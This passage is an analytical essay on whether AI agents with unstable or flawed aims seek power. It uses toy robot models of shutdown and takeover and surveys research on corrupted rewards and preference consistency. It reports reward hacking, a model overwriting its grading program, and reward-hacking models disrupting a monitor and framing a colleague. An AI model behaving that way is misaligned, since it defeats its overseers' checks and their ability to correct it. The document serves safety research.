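Hyperbolic discounting changes an agent's preferences in a regular way. A more extreme case would be a robot that gets new random aims at every step and doesn't know this will happen. Each new set of aims has a 0.9 chance of favouring staying on, which is roughly what the earlier shutdown formula gave for a patient robot with nine docks. These figures and the others below are illustrative, not published results.

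If we drew the robot's aims only once, it would give the same answer each time the supervisor offered to switch it off, so its chance of refusing all twenty offers would be 0.9. If we redraw its aims before every offer, that chance falls to $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The hopeful argument works here because a single draw that favours being off is enough to shut the robot down, and no later aim can turn it back on.

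Now suppose that the robot can seize power irreversibly at any step, and that each new aim has a 0.05 chance of favouring this. If the robot draws one aim and keeps it, the chance that it ever seizes power is 0.05. Drawing a new aim at every step made the robot easy to switch off, but it also raises the chance that the robot seizes power within fifty steps to $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 0.92.

An agent whose aims keep changing tends to end up in a state that can't be undone, even if only a few of its aims favour that state. A robot that goes to dock A can leave when its aim changes, but a robot that is permanently off or permanently in control can't go back. If at each step the robot has a 0.1 chance of being shut off permanently and a 0.05 chance of taking permanent control, it eventually ends up off two times in three and in control one time in three. If the supervisor always turns the robot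 back on after a shutdown, only the takeover is permanent, and given enough time it becomes nearly certain. Restarting an erratic AI without finding out what went wrong therefore gives it another chance to do something irreversible.

A takeover would usually need more than one step, however. Suppose it needs ten, and each new aim favours the plan with a chance of one half. A robot with a fixed aim that favoured the plan would finish in ten steps. With changing aims, the time depends on what happens to its progress whenever a new aim is against the plan:

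| Effect of an opposing aim | Average number of steps to finish |
|---|---|
| The robot does nothing, and its progress remains | 20 |
| The robot undoes one step | 110 |
| The robot loses all its progress | 2,046 |

The hopeful argument depends on a case like the last row, where the robot needs ten consecutive favourable aims. A plan that relies on secrecy may be like this, since a single confession would ruin it. But stored charge, money and copied software remain when the robot's aim changes, unless a later aim gives it a reason to discard them. Gathering resources is therefore closer to the first row, where inconsistency only doubles the time.

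These calculations matter less for a fully myopic agent, which looks only one step ahead and so has no long plans that a new aim could interrupt. Scrambling such an agent's aims adds little protection against long-term schemes and removes little long-term capability. It can still affect where the agent ends up, because an agent that chooses its next steps at random will eventually take an irreversible one if it keeps getting the chance.

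### Knowing that the aims will change

So far, the robot hasn't known that its aims will change. If it does know, its choice depends on how it judges the future.

Knowing that its aim will change makes the robot much easier to switch off if it judges everything by its present aim. If it stays on, it will choose the dock by its next aim, and judged by its present aim that dock is a random pick, worth 1/2 on average. The value of being off is also a random draw, so the robot prefers to stay on only half the time. Its chance of refusing twenty offers to be switched off is about one in a million.

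But if the robot could lock in its present aim, it could go to the dock it likes best now. Under any aim, it would rather keep running with the lock than without it, and under nine aims in ten, it would rather keep running with the lock than be off. So the first time it can use a lock, it does so with probability 0.9. This fixes its aims from then on, which makes locking another outcome that can't be undone.

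The robot might instead care about satisfying whatever aim it has *later*. It doesn't know that aim yet, so being off is worth 1/2 on average and going on to the best of nine docks is worth 0.9. This robot goes on every time, whatever it wants today. To study how an AI can avoid harmful side effects, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a related game in which a person tells an AI its objective only after a delay, and the AI maximises its expected performance over the plausible objectives. An AI in that position has a reason not to break things it may need later, but it has a similar reason not to be off when it learns its objective.

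### Does an agent have a reason to keep its goals?

Many writers assume that a capable agent would use the lock. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action it can predict would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original one.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject a version of this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Philosophical Studies, 2025). Their subject is instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. She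 never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

In an online discussion where Southan defended the paper, one critic used another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows she must keep the goal to finish painting it.

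*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* anticipates this objection. It accepts that leaving yourself without the means you will need is normally irrational, but makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Marian no longer has the goal when the wall goes unpainted, so she never fails at anything she is still trying to do. The critic replied that this kind of irrationality consists in not taking a step necessary for achieving a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian skips such a step while she still has the goal.

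The critic's argument seems stronger. If Marian threw away her only paintbrush on the first day, we would call that irrational without waiting to see whether the wall got painted. Throwing away the goal seems no different, unless having a goal means caring about the wall only for as long as one has the goal. Another commenter suspected this, and said that a goal in this sense no longer works like a desire. A system that makes the decisions it expects to achieve its goal won't decide to abandon that goal.

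Several commenters thought the argument worked only for very myopic agents. In their example, two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one also changes the agent's goal from paperclips to cakes. An agent that counts only the next batch of paperclips can take either action, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make has to avoid the change. Southan replied that myopia is irrelevant because the paper is about what rationality requires, not what any particular agent will do. He agreed that preserving a goal is usually useful, but denied that abandoning one is irrational.

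For an AI, the prediction is what we need, and it depends on how the AI scores a future in which its values have changed. One commenter in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* wrote down two possibilities:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is the agent's present values, and $V_t$ is the values it will have at time $t$. An agent that maximises the sum on the left has a reason to protect its present values, like the robot with the lock. An agent that maximises the sum on the right would, if it could, give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. For example, it might want only that the warehouse stay as it is. Such an agent would lose interest in most of what power could get it, though it might still protect the conditions that satisfy its new values.

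The commenter expected developers to build AI systems of the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it differs from the original argument, which was supposed to apply to any superintelligence, however alien. This claim is narrower, but it would still cover the systems people are likely to build.

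### When parts of an agent disagree

An agent may also have several aims at once, or different aims in different situations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories about AI takeovers usually assume a single optimiser whose one goal determines everything else it does. Humans aren't like this, as DragonGod also argued. Language models aren't obviously like this either, because their responses to different prompts can seem to express incompatible values.

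A system with conflicting goals can still be effective. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes *internal coherence*, which is whether the parts of a system push towards the same end, from *behavioural flexibility*, which is whether the system can get around obstacles. Its example of low coherence is an ant with a parasite. The ant forages for food, which helps it to survive, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. A system with a series of inconsistent goals could be much more flexible than the ant and overcome whatever obstacles stood in the way of its current goal.

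Whether conflicting preferences prevent power-seeking depends on whether the parts of the agent can agree about power. Suppose one part of a warehouse robot wants parcels at dock A and another wants them at dock B. Each part now gets 5 parcels a day to its preferred dock. If the robot took over the warehouse's forklifts, it could move 30 parcels a day. If the parts expected to share these equally, each would get 15, so both would favour taking the forklifts even though they disagree about the destination.

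The agreement breaks down if the parts expect to fight over the forklifts. Suppose whichever part gains control will send all 30 parcels to its own dock, and the A part is nine times as likely to win. The B part can then expect only 3 parcels a day, fewer than it gets now, so it has a reason to obstruct the plan. It may even prefer shutdown, if it would rather have no deliveries than see everything go to dock A. More power would let the winning part impose its preferences more fully, so parts that can't trust one another have a reason to keep the whole agent weak.

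The risk also depends on how the parts make decisions. Suppose an agent has ten parts, each with an independent 0.2 chance of favouring an irreversible grab for power. If every part has a veto, the chance that all ten approve is about one in ten million. If the parts take turns and each can act alone while in charge, the chance that at least one makes the grab is 0.89. An agent with ten conflicting aims can therefore be far safer or far more dangerous than an agent with one, depending on whether a single part can block the others or act without them.

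An AI's aims may depend on context, so that different preferences guide it at different times. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that the standard takeover stories rely on an AI whose preferences are the same in every context and concern outcomes beyond its current task. Without such preferences, an AI that began a plan in one context might have no reason to continue it in the next. This is a real obstacle to a long conspiracy, and the stories need an explanation of how an AI would come to have such preferences.

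But an AI can gain power without having the same preferences everywhere if the results of its actions last, as in the first row of the table. Suppose a system wants more computing power only when it is working on difficult calculations. During one such task, it gives itself permanent access to a second computer. When it moves on to writing emails, it no longer wants more computing power, but it has no reason to give up the access. It therefore starts the next difficult calculation with two computers instead of one.

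## What happens to models trained on damaged rewards?

We chose the aims of the agents in the last few sections. Experimenters can't write an aim directly into a language model, but they can damage the reward it trains on and see what it learns. Most of these experiments measured skill, and only a few recent ones looked for anything like power-seeking.

### A reversed reward

The sign-flipped robot has a real counterpart. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue passages from books in a style that people liked. People picked the best of four continuations, and a separate reward model learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then learned to write continuations that maximised

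$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for continuation $y$ of passage $x$. The fraction compares the continuation's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. The second term therefore penalises text that the original model would rarely have written, and β sets the size of the penalty. With 5,000 human comparisons, this method produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time.

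Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of $R$ would usually produce incoherent text, because the penalty for strange writing would become a reward for it. But the same bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the penalty still applied and the model in effect maximised $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$. It was trained to write what people would like least while staying close to natural language. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

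Ziegler and colleagues describe the output as maximally bad rather than gibberish. The model kept its command of English while pursuing the opposite of the intended aim, although they published no measurements of the accident, so a slight decline in its writing can't be ruled out. It had learned English during pretraining, before it received any of this reward, and the penalty kept it close to its pretrained state. The accident is not evidence about power-seeking, because a model that writes 24 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time has no resources or control to gain. The training used γ = 1 and did not vary the horizon.

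### Better agents, worse results

A reversed reward is an unusual mistake. Designers more often reward something close to their aim but not identical to it, like the barcode count. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this kind of error in four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and scored each agent on both its flawed reward and the true one.

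In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute, but the reward was for a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but it made the average commute much longer because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

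The true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size, much as the blocking strategy in Harris and Suo's maze appeared abruptly as γ rose. Agents that trained for longer or controlled their cars more precisely also tended to earn less true reward. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, so it isn't enough for a reward to agree with the designers' aim most of the time.

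Some errors did no harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points. (A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

These agents learned their skills from the flawed reward itself, unlike GPT-2, which could already write. The error didn't make them worse at learning. The larger traffic agents were more capable than the smaller ones but produced less of what their designers wanted. Nobody measured whether the agents sought power, and the parked car shows only that an agent found a good solution to the wrong problem. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' size, training time, precision and information, but not how far ahead they looked.

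### Rewards from a coin toss

A reward can also be wrong without favouring anything in particular. Developers now commonly train language models to reason by having a program check their answers. The model answers a maths problem several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, subtracts the group's average from each reward and then rescales the result. If one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling the right answer gets 0.75 and the others get -0.25. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

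Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker with something close to a coin toss. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems. Shao and colleagues also tried other rewards that carried little or no correct information:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
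| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss favours no answer, so on average it shouldn't push the model in any direction. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent anyway, because that would take it above 1, so the limit only restricts how far it can fall. For a word with a probability of 0.01, the limit restricts both rises and falls. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

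In this case, the model often reasoned by writing computer code that it never ran. Training strengthened this useful habit from pretraining, raising the share of answers with such code from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent, even when the reward was meaningless. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other model families, often gained nothing from the same training.

Other researchers disputed the size of the gain and its cause. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official scores for the same models and found discrepancies. If a model's reported starting score is too low, some of its later gain may come from how it was tested. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and extracts no information from the reward.

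The model may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to this contamination and tests random, inverted and wrong-label rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. It counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model could also start getting questions right because it reasons better, so this method assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

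### What pretraining had already supplied

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used random rewards to train copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development. Copies from pretraining improved little, but copies saved after mid-training began, a later stage with more carefully chosen material, improved a lot in some runs. The earliest copies barely improved even when they were rewarded for correct answers.

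Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of its training data. They took one copy of a model from the end of pretraining and another from shortly after mid-training began, then trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. When the earlier copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy 13.7. The later copy must already have had something the earlier one lacked, which training could bring out.

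They also replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, one run improved from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without that instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent. Apparently, a model that already has the relevant skill can improve just by practising the right kind of behaviour, even on meaningless questions.

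The best runs improved far more than the average. With answers from the earlier copy, the later one rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent in its best run, but gained only 4.5 points on average. Although the reward contained no information about which answers were right, picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the right answers. Random rewards are therefore not a dependable way to make a model more capable, but they help explain how a model can keep its skill, or even appear to gain some, when its reward is meaningless.

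### Answer keys that are wrong

The 24.1-point gain from incorrect answers depended partly on answers that were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' "incorrect" labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and the checker sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4 per cent of the labels from the full set, leaving 12,769 problems with labels they believed were wrong.

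When trained on the cleaned set of wrong labels, the same Qwen model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels, 10 points lower on the AIME competition problems and 8.5 points lower on the AMC ones. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In the original experiment, the gap between correct and incorrect labels on MATH-500 had been 5 points.

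Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. That is too sweeping for the coin-toss result, because a coin toss uses no labels and can't benefit from accidentally correct ones. But they did find damage that a single accuracy score would not show. The model did better than before training when it had one attempt at each problem, but up to 6.1 per cent worse when it had several attempts and needed only one to succeed. Its answers were also 5 to 24 per cent shorter than those of the model trained on correct labels.

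This probably happened because the wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes. The model received 149 per cent more reward on them than on correct labels, since it only had to repeat errors it was already likely to make. It soon became confident and stopped trying other approaches.

A random answer key did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as the "right" answer to each problem, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 per cent below its score before training. A random key rewards only one number per problem, which is nearly always wrong, whereas a coin toss is equally likely to reward right and wrong answers.

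Ordinary human mistakes also lowered performance, even in large models. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a widely used dataset for training models to write database queries. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

A smaller share of wrong labels does less damage. In the maths experiments, accuracy fell by 1.5 per cent when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 per cent when all of them were. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaces correct answers with the model's most frequent mistake, but reports near-normal performance in most settings when up to 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. The two results are compatible if a loss of a few points counts as near normal. The effect of wrong labels also varies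 between models. A Llama model learned wrong answers almost as quickly as right ones, which suggests it was memorising answers.

### When the errors average out

In other experiments, the key is correct but the checker sometimes marks answers incorrectly. A checker may reject "0.5", for instance, because the key has "1/2". Real checkers often make such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5 per cent were correct.

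Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, and that these errors are otherwise random. If $r^*$ is the reward that the answer deserves and $\tilde r$ is the reward it gets, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.3$, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but right answers still get more reward. Gupta and Joshi call this gap $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. The smaller $J$ is, the more examples the model needs to tell right answers from wrong ones.

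As long as $J$ is positive, this kind of noise changes only the scale of the expected reward, not the ranking of answers. A model trained on a reward with many random errors can therefore still learn a consistent and correct aim. If $J$ is 0, right and wrong answers get the same expected reward. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers get more, as with a sign error.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether noise affects only how fast a model learns or also where it ends up. In Gupta and Joshi's account of its results, a positive $J$ slows learning, a $J$ of 0 stops it, and a negative $J$ makes performance collapse. The type of error can also matter when $J$ is the same. In a coding experiment with $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly right answers rejected and 14.6 when they were mostly wrong answers accepted. It scored 20.8 without errors.

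Other figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that some models tolerate much more reward noise than others. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, so that $J$ was 0.2, a Qwen model still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed just 30 per cent, although $J$ was then 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

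If designers know how often the checker errs, they can try to correct for the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections and report that both improve reasoning when the checker is noisy. Zhu and Kang tried one of them on their wrong labels and supplied the true error rates, but performance did not consistently improve. The correction assumes that errors are random. A wrong label produces the same error every time the model attempts that question, so more attempts don't average it out.

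### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Reward errors do the most damage when a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with arithmetic problems in which the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under normal training. When the checker instead accepted any response starting with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

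For a model to learn to use the trigger, it must already use it occasionally, so that training has something to reinforce, and the trigger must earn more reward than the model's usual answers. A model that already gets most problems right has little to gain from a trigger that works half the time, but it would still gain from one that always works. Once it has learned to use a trigger that always works, its right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

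The same thing can happen when another language model checks the answers. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became the two words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A small model that could overwrite its grading program did so 99.9 per cent of the time and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems.

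But an exploitable reward doesn't always ruin a model. In one coding experiment, the tests let some incorrect programs through, which inflated the training reward by about eight points, but performance on separate problems hardly changed. Even a model that scores near zero may be able to do more than its score suggests. Mao and colleagues found that two copies of OLMo, both with 3.5 per cent accuracy, could reach 8.5 and 55 per cent after the same training on correct rewards. A model that writes "python" instead of solving problems could also have unused ability, but testing this would require retraining it on a sound reward.

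The hopeful argument seems strongest here, because a model that produces only empty answers won't take over anything. But developers would scrap that model, just as they would scrap the robot that hauls parcels in circles. They are more likely to release a model that has learned to cheat on a few tests and still does everything else well.

### Does learning to cheat make a model seek power?

None of the experiments so far measured power-seeking. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a study that came closer. They trained models on coding tasks that allowed *reward hacking*, which here meant passing the tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this then behaved badly in unrelated situations. The evaluations included questions about the model's values and opportunities to disrupt a system that monitored it or to frame a colleague.

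The result matters here because the reward was for passing tests and had nothing to do with monitors or colleagues. A model that learned only "make the tests pass" would have a misspecified but narrow aim. If it instead learned something broader, such as "get around whatever is checking the work", the same small error in the reward could make it resist oversight elsewhere.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with four open models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. A model could cheat on the coding tasks by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that the program treated as equal to everything, or adding a file that changed how the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described these tricks but asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the model had first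 trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them.

Cheating was easy to reproduce, but the wider bad behaviour was not. With the tricks in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most of the settings. With the documents, both OLMo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. In the worst run of this version, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave misaligned responses in 12.8 per cent of cases, averaged across all the tests. Most of these came from one scenario, in which the model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials. It disrupted the monitor in only 4 per cent of trials and gave misaligned answers to 5.5 per cent of the questions about alignment.

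Disrupting a monitor is the closest of these behaviours to avoiding shutdown. The larger OLMo model disrupted the monitor in 9 and 15 per cent of trials in its two runs with the documents. The smaller GPT-OSS model did so in 18 per cent of trials in one of its worst runs with the tricks in the prompt. These figures come from a single invented scenario, and partly from runs picked for being the worst, so they aren't estimates of how often such models would disrupt a monitor in practice.

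The researchers trained some models in the same way but with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of cheating from that of further training. The larger OLMo model was clearly more misaligned if it had been able to cheat. The difference was less certain for the smaller one, because the version that couldn't cheat also became somewhat more misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat and became significantly *less* misaligned.

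The documents may also have caused some of the misalignment. Anthropic had found that the documents alone had no such effect, but in the repeat, the larger model in each family became more misaligned after reading them, before it had received any reward for cheating.

Results also conflict on whether telling a model it may cheat reduces the misalignment that follows. Anthropic found that explicitly permitting the tricks during training did reduce it, even though the reward stayed the same. This makes sense if the model generalizes from what it does, since using a trick with permission isn't defiance. In the repeat, though, the prompts that encouraged cheating led to some of the highest rates of framing colleagues and disrupting monitors. The differences were small and uncertain, so they don't refute Anthropic's result, but they make it hard to rely on.

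The open models may have memorised the three tricks without learning anything more general. When another researcher deleted the written reasoning from one model's responses and let it continue from there, it still cheated in all 20 samples but could no longer solve the actual problems. Its cheating seems to have become a fixed routine that needed no planning. Training on a wider range of loopholes might make a general habit of cheating easier to learn than a long list of tricks, but the experiment did not test this.

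The experiments on random and wrong rewards and those on cheating weren't designed to vary the model's horizon. They mostly scored one complete answer or program at a time, so a trick earned its reward as soon as the checker ran. A lower γ wouldn't remove the incentive to use a trick that is rewarded immediately. It's also unclear whether it would stop the wider misbehaviour, since training hadn't rewarded the models for disrupting a monitor, which they did in an unrelated scenario. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same flawed rewards over short and long tasks, then giving each copy a chance to disable its monitor. MONA, which rewards each step immediately, provides part of this comparison because it changes the horizon used in training.

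## How consistent are the preferences of current language models?

Training experiments can show how a damaged reward changes a model's behaviour, but they rarely show what the model ends up preferring. Some researchers have tried to measure preferences directly by giving a model thousands of choices and checking whether a single utility function fits all its answers. If one does, the model's preferences are consistent in the behavioural sense, though they may not be the ones its designers wanted.

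### From answers to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including some in which the model receives something, such as a kayak or $500,000, and others that affect the wider world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". Because answers can vary, they usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

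They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$, and its utility on any one occasion varies around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The model chooses outcome A over outcome B with probability $\Phi(z)$, where

$$z = \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}$$

and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If outcome A has an average utility of 2, outcome B has an average of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose A 92 per cent of the time.

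A computer can find best-fitting utilities even for random answers, so Mazeika and colleagues held back some of the choices and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted them. They also picked outcomes three at a time and looked for cycles, like the robot's circular preferences among the docks. A model that chose between each pair at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

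They tested 23 models and used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a measure of scale. The higher a model's score, the better the utilities predicted its choices and the fewer cycles it produced. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples were cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

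Larger models were also more likely to value some things as a means to others. In one scenario, working hard made a promotion more likely, and the utility models assigned to working hard roughly matched the utility of its likely outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the scenario so that hard work made promotion less likely, the two no longer matched. Instrumental convergence depends on agents valuing things as means, although these scenarios weren't specifically about power.

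### How models value the future

In another test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, while a fixed discount factor fitted them poorly. Across the other models, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, and the fixed discount factor fitted them worse.

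A hyperbolic discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Suppose two agents value money a year away at 45 per cent of its present value. If one discounts by a fixed factor each year and the other discounts hyperbolically, the first values money five years away at about 2 per cent of its present value and the second at about 14 per cent. A model that seems to discount steeply over a few months may therefore still give some weight to the distant future.

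Hyperbolic discounting also made the robot prepare for a large delivery and then abandon it for a small one. A model could therefore rank outcomes with hardly any cycles and still reverse its choice as a reward came closer. The experiment doesn't show that models do this, because every question compared a delayed sum with money now. To find a reversal, researchers would have to offer two delayed sums and then bring both closer. Mazeika and colleagues also left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. A language model has little use for money, so its answers may only reflect how people write about money.

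### When position decides the answer

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, especially when they have no strong preference. In close cases, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever order the options came in, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt requires a choice. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and the researchers found that utilities fitted to these averages predicted the remaining choices better.

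Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count the same behaviour as inconsistency. They asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. One set of tasks had 200 Quora-style questions, and another had 180 professional assignments from a collection called GDPval. The researchers randomised the order of the two options each time, so a model that always picked the first one would produce cycles by chance.

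More capable models produced fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. After Wang and colleagues removed the six models with the strongest position bias, it was −0.60. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.43, and could be due to chance (p = 0.13). On the professional assignments, the correlation without the biased models was −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

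Much of the apparent trend on the professional assignments may therefore come from weaker models that chose an option because of its position. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured whichever assignment was listed first by odds of 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had less position bias, perhaps because they considered both options more fully. Wang and colleagues still prefer the results with all the models included, because a cycle of preferences is inconsistent whatever causes it.

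Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options makes sense for estimating which outcomes it ranks highest. But a deployed model usually receives its options in only one order, so predicting its behaviour requires taking its position bias into account.

### Harder tests of a single ranking

Even a model with no cycles can fail other tests of consistency. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between financial assets described by their expected return and risk. The models did perfectly or almost perfectly on transitivity, and rejected assets that were clearly worse. They did worst at valuing an asset the same wherever it appeared in the list and at *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two.

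Suppose a model chooses asset A 60 per cent of the time and asset B 40 per cent. We then add asset C, which is clearly worse than A, and the model chooses it 10 per cent of the time. A and B should now get 54 and 36 per cent, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If they get 63 and 27 per cent instead, adding C has strengthened the preference for A over B, though neither asset has changed. Buchanan and Foster found that such changes mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one asset to another, and seldom which one it preferred. The model's choice was therefore likely to change only when two assets were nearly tied.

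Another test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven steps. They compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladders, 20 times each. A model should be at least as likely to choose a higher step over a given statement as a lower one. For instance, if it prefers a good hospital to a new park, it should also prefer an excellent hospital to the park.

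On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences passed. But when the models compared two steps from the same sequence directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could pick the better of two hospitals, yet when the alternative was a park, they sometimes chose the better hospital less often than the worse one.

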